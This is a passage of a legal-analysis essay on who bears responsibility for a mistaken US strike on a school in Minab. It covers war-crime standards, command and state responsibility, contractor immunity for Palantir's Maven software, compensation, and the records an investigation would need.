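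Lawyers disagree about the threshold for a war crime. Just Security applies the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, under which even gross negligence isn't enough. Human Rights Watch says recklessness can be enough. The major's conduct would probably not be a war crime under either test. Approving targets despite alerts about old records, as CNN reported of the Iran campaign, would be more likely to count as one under the recklessness test.

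Command responsibility is hard to apply to mistaken strikes. According to Just Security, a commander must have known of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it. This is harder to prove than the treaty's standard for military commanders, which covers what they should have known. The treaty applies the "consciously disregarded" test to civilian superiors. Both standards require an underlying crime, so the doctrine does not make a commander liable for a strike that resulted only from honest mistakes.

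These tests also work better for a single attack than for a long list of targets. Suppose a commander approves 500 targets with old records, and experience suggests that one such record in 100 is wrong. The commander should expect about five mistakes but has no particular reason to doubt the record for any one building. A prosecutor would have to show that accepting a known risk across the whole list amounts to recklessness about the school.

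A state can be responsible for a mistaken strike even if no guilty individual is identified. Outlook India's *US Strike On Iran School In Minab* cites an official who told AP that American military records had identified the building as a school years earlier. The records reveal little about what the approving officer knew, but they are strong evidence on whether the United States took feasible precautions, because it already had the information. According to Just Security, the United States reads a good-faith qualifier into the rule against attacking civilian objects, so American lawyers could argue that a reasonable mistake broke no rule.

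Finding a court to hear a claim over a mistaken strike is difficult. After the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Iran sued at the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States paid $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians killed, about $249,000 each, without admitting liability. Iran had relied partly on a 1955 friendship treaty, which the United States has since ended, and partly on a civil aviation convention, which would not cover a strike on a school.

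Families can't easily sue either, because American law bars most claims over combat and over events abroad. That leaves voluntary condolence payments, for which Congress authorised up to $3 million a year in the defence act for fiscal 2020. At the Kunduz rate of $6,000 a death, payments for the 157 deaths that Airwars counted at Minab would total $942,000.

### Honest mistakes and trust in software

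Serious crimes usually require a guilty state of mind. An officer who sincerely believes a building is a naval depot does not intend to attack a school, and so is not guilty of crimes that require that intent. The officer can still be charged with dereliction if he or she was careless in forming that belief, but the charge fails if the belief was reasonable.

These standards make sense because commanders have to act on what they know at the time, and an enemy can deceive even careful ones. Crootof, who wants more accountability for accidents, still calls the standards appropriate. But under these standards, the worse the information a command gives its officers, the easier it is for each of them to show that a mistake was honest.

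The major's defence depends largely on whether it was right to trust the screen. It is strong if written instructions said that Maven flagged every record more than two years old and tests had confirmed this. It is weaker if the major only assumed so, as some Central Command staff reportedly did, though it would improve if training had not covered what Maven checks. If the screen showed the picture's date, the major had the evidence and didn't use it. An officer who dismissed an alert with time to order a new picture would have little defence.

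How much an officer must check before a strike also depends on the time available. Just Security argues that relying on years-old data is hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target when it is a fixed site that anyone could see in commercial images. An officer might reasonably act on much less information against a launcher about to fire.

An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, considers a faster case, in which a commander has 90 seconds to approve an ally's AI recommendation and the legal adviser has 30. It proposes a script in which the lawyer first asks whether the target is lawful on evidence the staff hold "independent of the AI". That is a good question, but it would have to go further for a case like Minab, because anyone who checked Maven against the official database would have found the same wrong label.

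Another weakness of reasonableness as a safeguard is that it depends partly on what other trained officers do. Once everyone in a headquarters trusts what Maven shows, an officer who trusts it too looks reasonable. Any fault then lies mostly with whoever let the practice grow without measuring how often Maven misses an outdated record. Without a published figure for this, neither a prosecutor nor a defence lawyer could easily show how far officers should have trusted Maven.

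### Palantir and the protection of contractors

Palantir denied responsibility both for the data in Maven and for finding flaws in it, Hindustan Times reported. The denial is fair about the data, since the Defense Intelligence Agency was responsible for the database. Whether it is fair about finding flaws depends on what Palantir promised, which the public record doesn't settle. If the company told staff through its contract, manuals or trainers that Maven would catch outdated records, it would share responsibility for their trust in the system, but if it warned them that Maven didn't do this, the command would be at fault.

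A lawsuit would be unlikely to settle the question. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military suppliers from claims over a faulty design if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier had disclosed any dangers known to it but not to the government. These conditions are hard to apply to software that changes every week, because it may be unclear which specification the government approved.

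A second protection covers combat. Relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that helped build the Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both, holding that the law imposes no duty of reasonable care towards people whom the military attacks in combat, even by mistake. Courts have differed over how far such protection extends when a contractor departs from its instructions. But the facts of *Koohi* resemble those of Minab closely enough to discourage the families' lawyers.

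Crootof says that taxpayers, troops and foreign civilians therefore bear the consequences of defects, and that suppliers build dependable products mainly to win the next contract. That incentive looks weak here, because Feinberg ordered Maven's permanent adoption nine days after the school strike, before anyone had established what part the software played. The Pentagon could still enforce its contract by demanding repairs or withholding payment, but only if Maven had failed to meet a written requirement. There may never have been a written requirement to flag old intelligence.

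### Is the institution to blame?

Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, argues that the Defense Department's process for choosing targets would have been deeply flawed with or without a language model, so whether AI was involved is the wrong question. She notes that a study of more than 2,000 incidents attributed half of those that harmed civilians in Afghanistan to misidentification, long before Maven was in wide use. In her view, AI spreads such errors faster and adds new ones, and putting a person in the loop doesn't eliminate them. She argues that the Pentagon already knew how to reduce these errors and chose to stop doing so.

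The evidence on Minab mostly supports her. The wrong label was older than the software, and several people reviewed the site without correcting it. Punishing the last officer to approve the site would not correct the database.

An institution can't stand trial or be denied promotion. If the analyst blames the database, its managers blame their budget, the major blames Maven and Palantir blames the data, each may be partly right and nobody answers for 157 deaths. For this reason Just Security, which also sees a systemic failure, insists that a human "must remain accountable at the point of approval". That rule could put the blame on a tired major with two minutes per target, who had less power over the outcome than almost anyone of higher rank.

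The two positions overlap, since Crootof also wants leaders to answer for reckless choices. An institutional failure consists of decisions, most of which can be traced to particular people. Someone set the deadline for the first day's target list, someone approved targets with old records, and someone cut the civilian-harm team after Central Command had warned against it. An inquiry could ask what each person knew and what they could have done instead. Few of those decisions would be crimes, but a reprimand or dismissal doesn't require a crime, and at least one general received administrative discipline after Kunduz.

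Crootof proposes a way to compensate civilians harmed by accident without requiring proof that anyone committed a war crime. Paying compensation would also give the Pentagon a reason to prevent accidents. But $6,000 a death is tiny beside a budget request of more than $1.5 billion for Maven access, so the payments would have to be much higher to change anyone's behaviour.

### What an investigator would need

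A log of what Maven displayed and what each user did would answer only some of these questions. The Cove suggests adding the model's identifier, its confidence score and the origin of its data to the review after every AI-assisted strike. Those details would help to test the software. To decide who was at fault, an investigator would also need:

- the target folder exactly as it stood at approval, before anyone corrected it
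- the history of the database entry, including who last reviewed it, and the analyst's 2019 remark with the names of those who could read it
- any request for vetting, or the decision to go without it
- the validation board's notes, the legal advice and the estimate of civilian harm
- the orders that gave each person authority to approve targets
- training materials and messages about what Maven was supposed to check
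- Palantir's contract and any warnings it gave about Maven's limits

Launch records also matter, because accounts of the time between the missiles differ widely. A surviving teacher put it at less than a minute, while a photo caption carried by Fox News gives about 40 minutes. Somebody might have reassessed the target in 40 minutes, but nobody could have in under a minute. Just Security treats a second launch without any reassessment as a separate concern under the duty to take constant care to spare civilians.

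The investigator would also need a working copy of Maven as it was in February. Central Command and Palantir have changed it dozens of times since the strike, so today's version might flag the school immediately and not show what the staff saw. Neither has said publicly whether it kept the February version.
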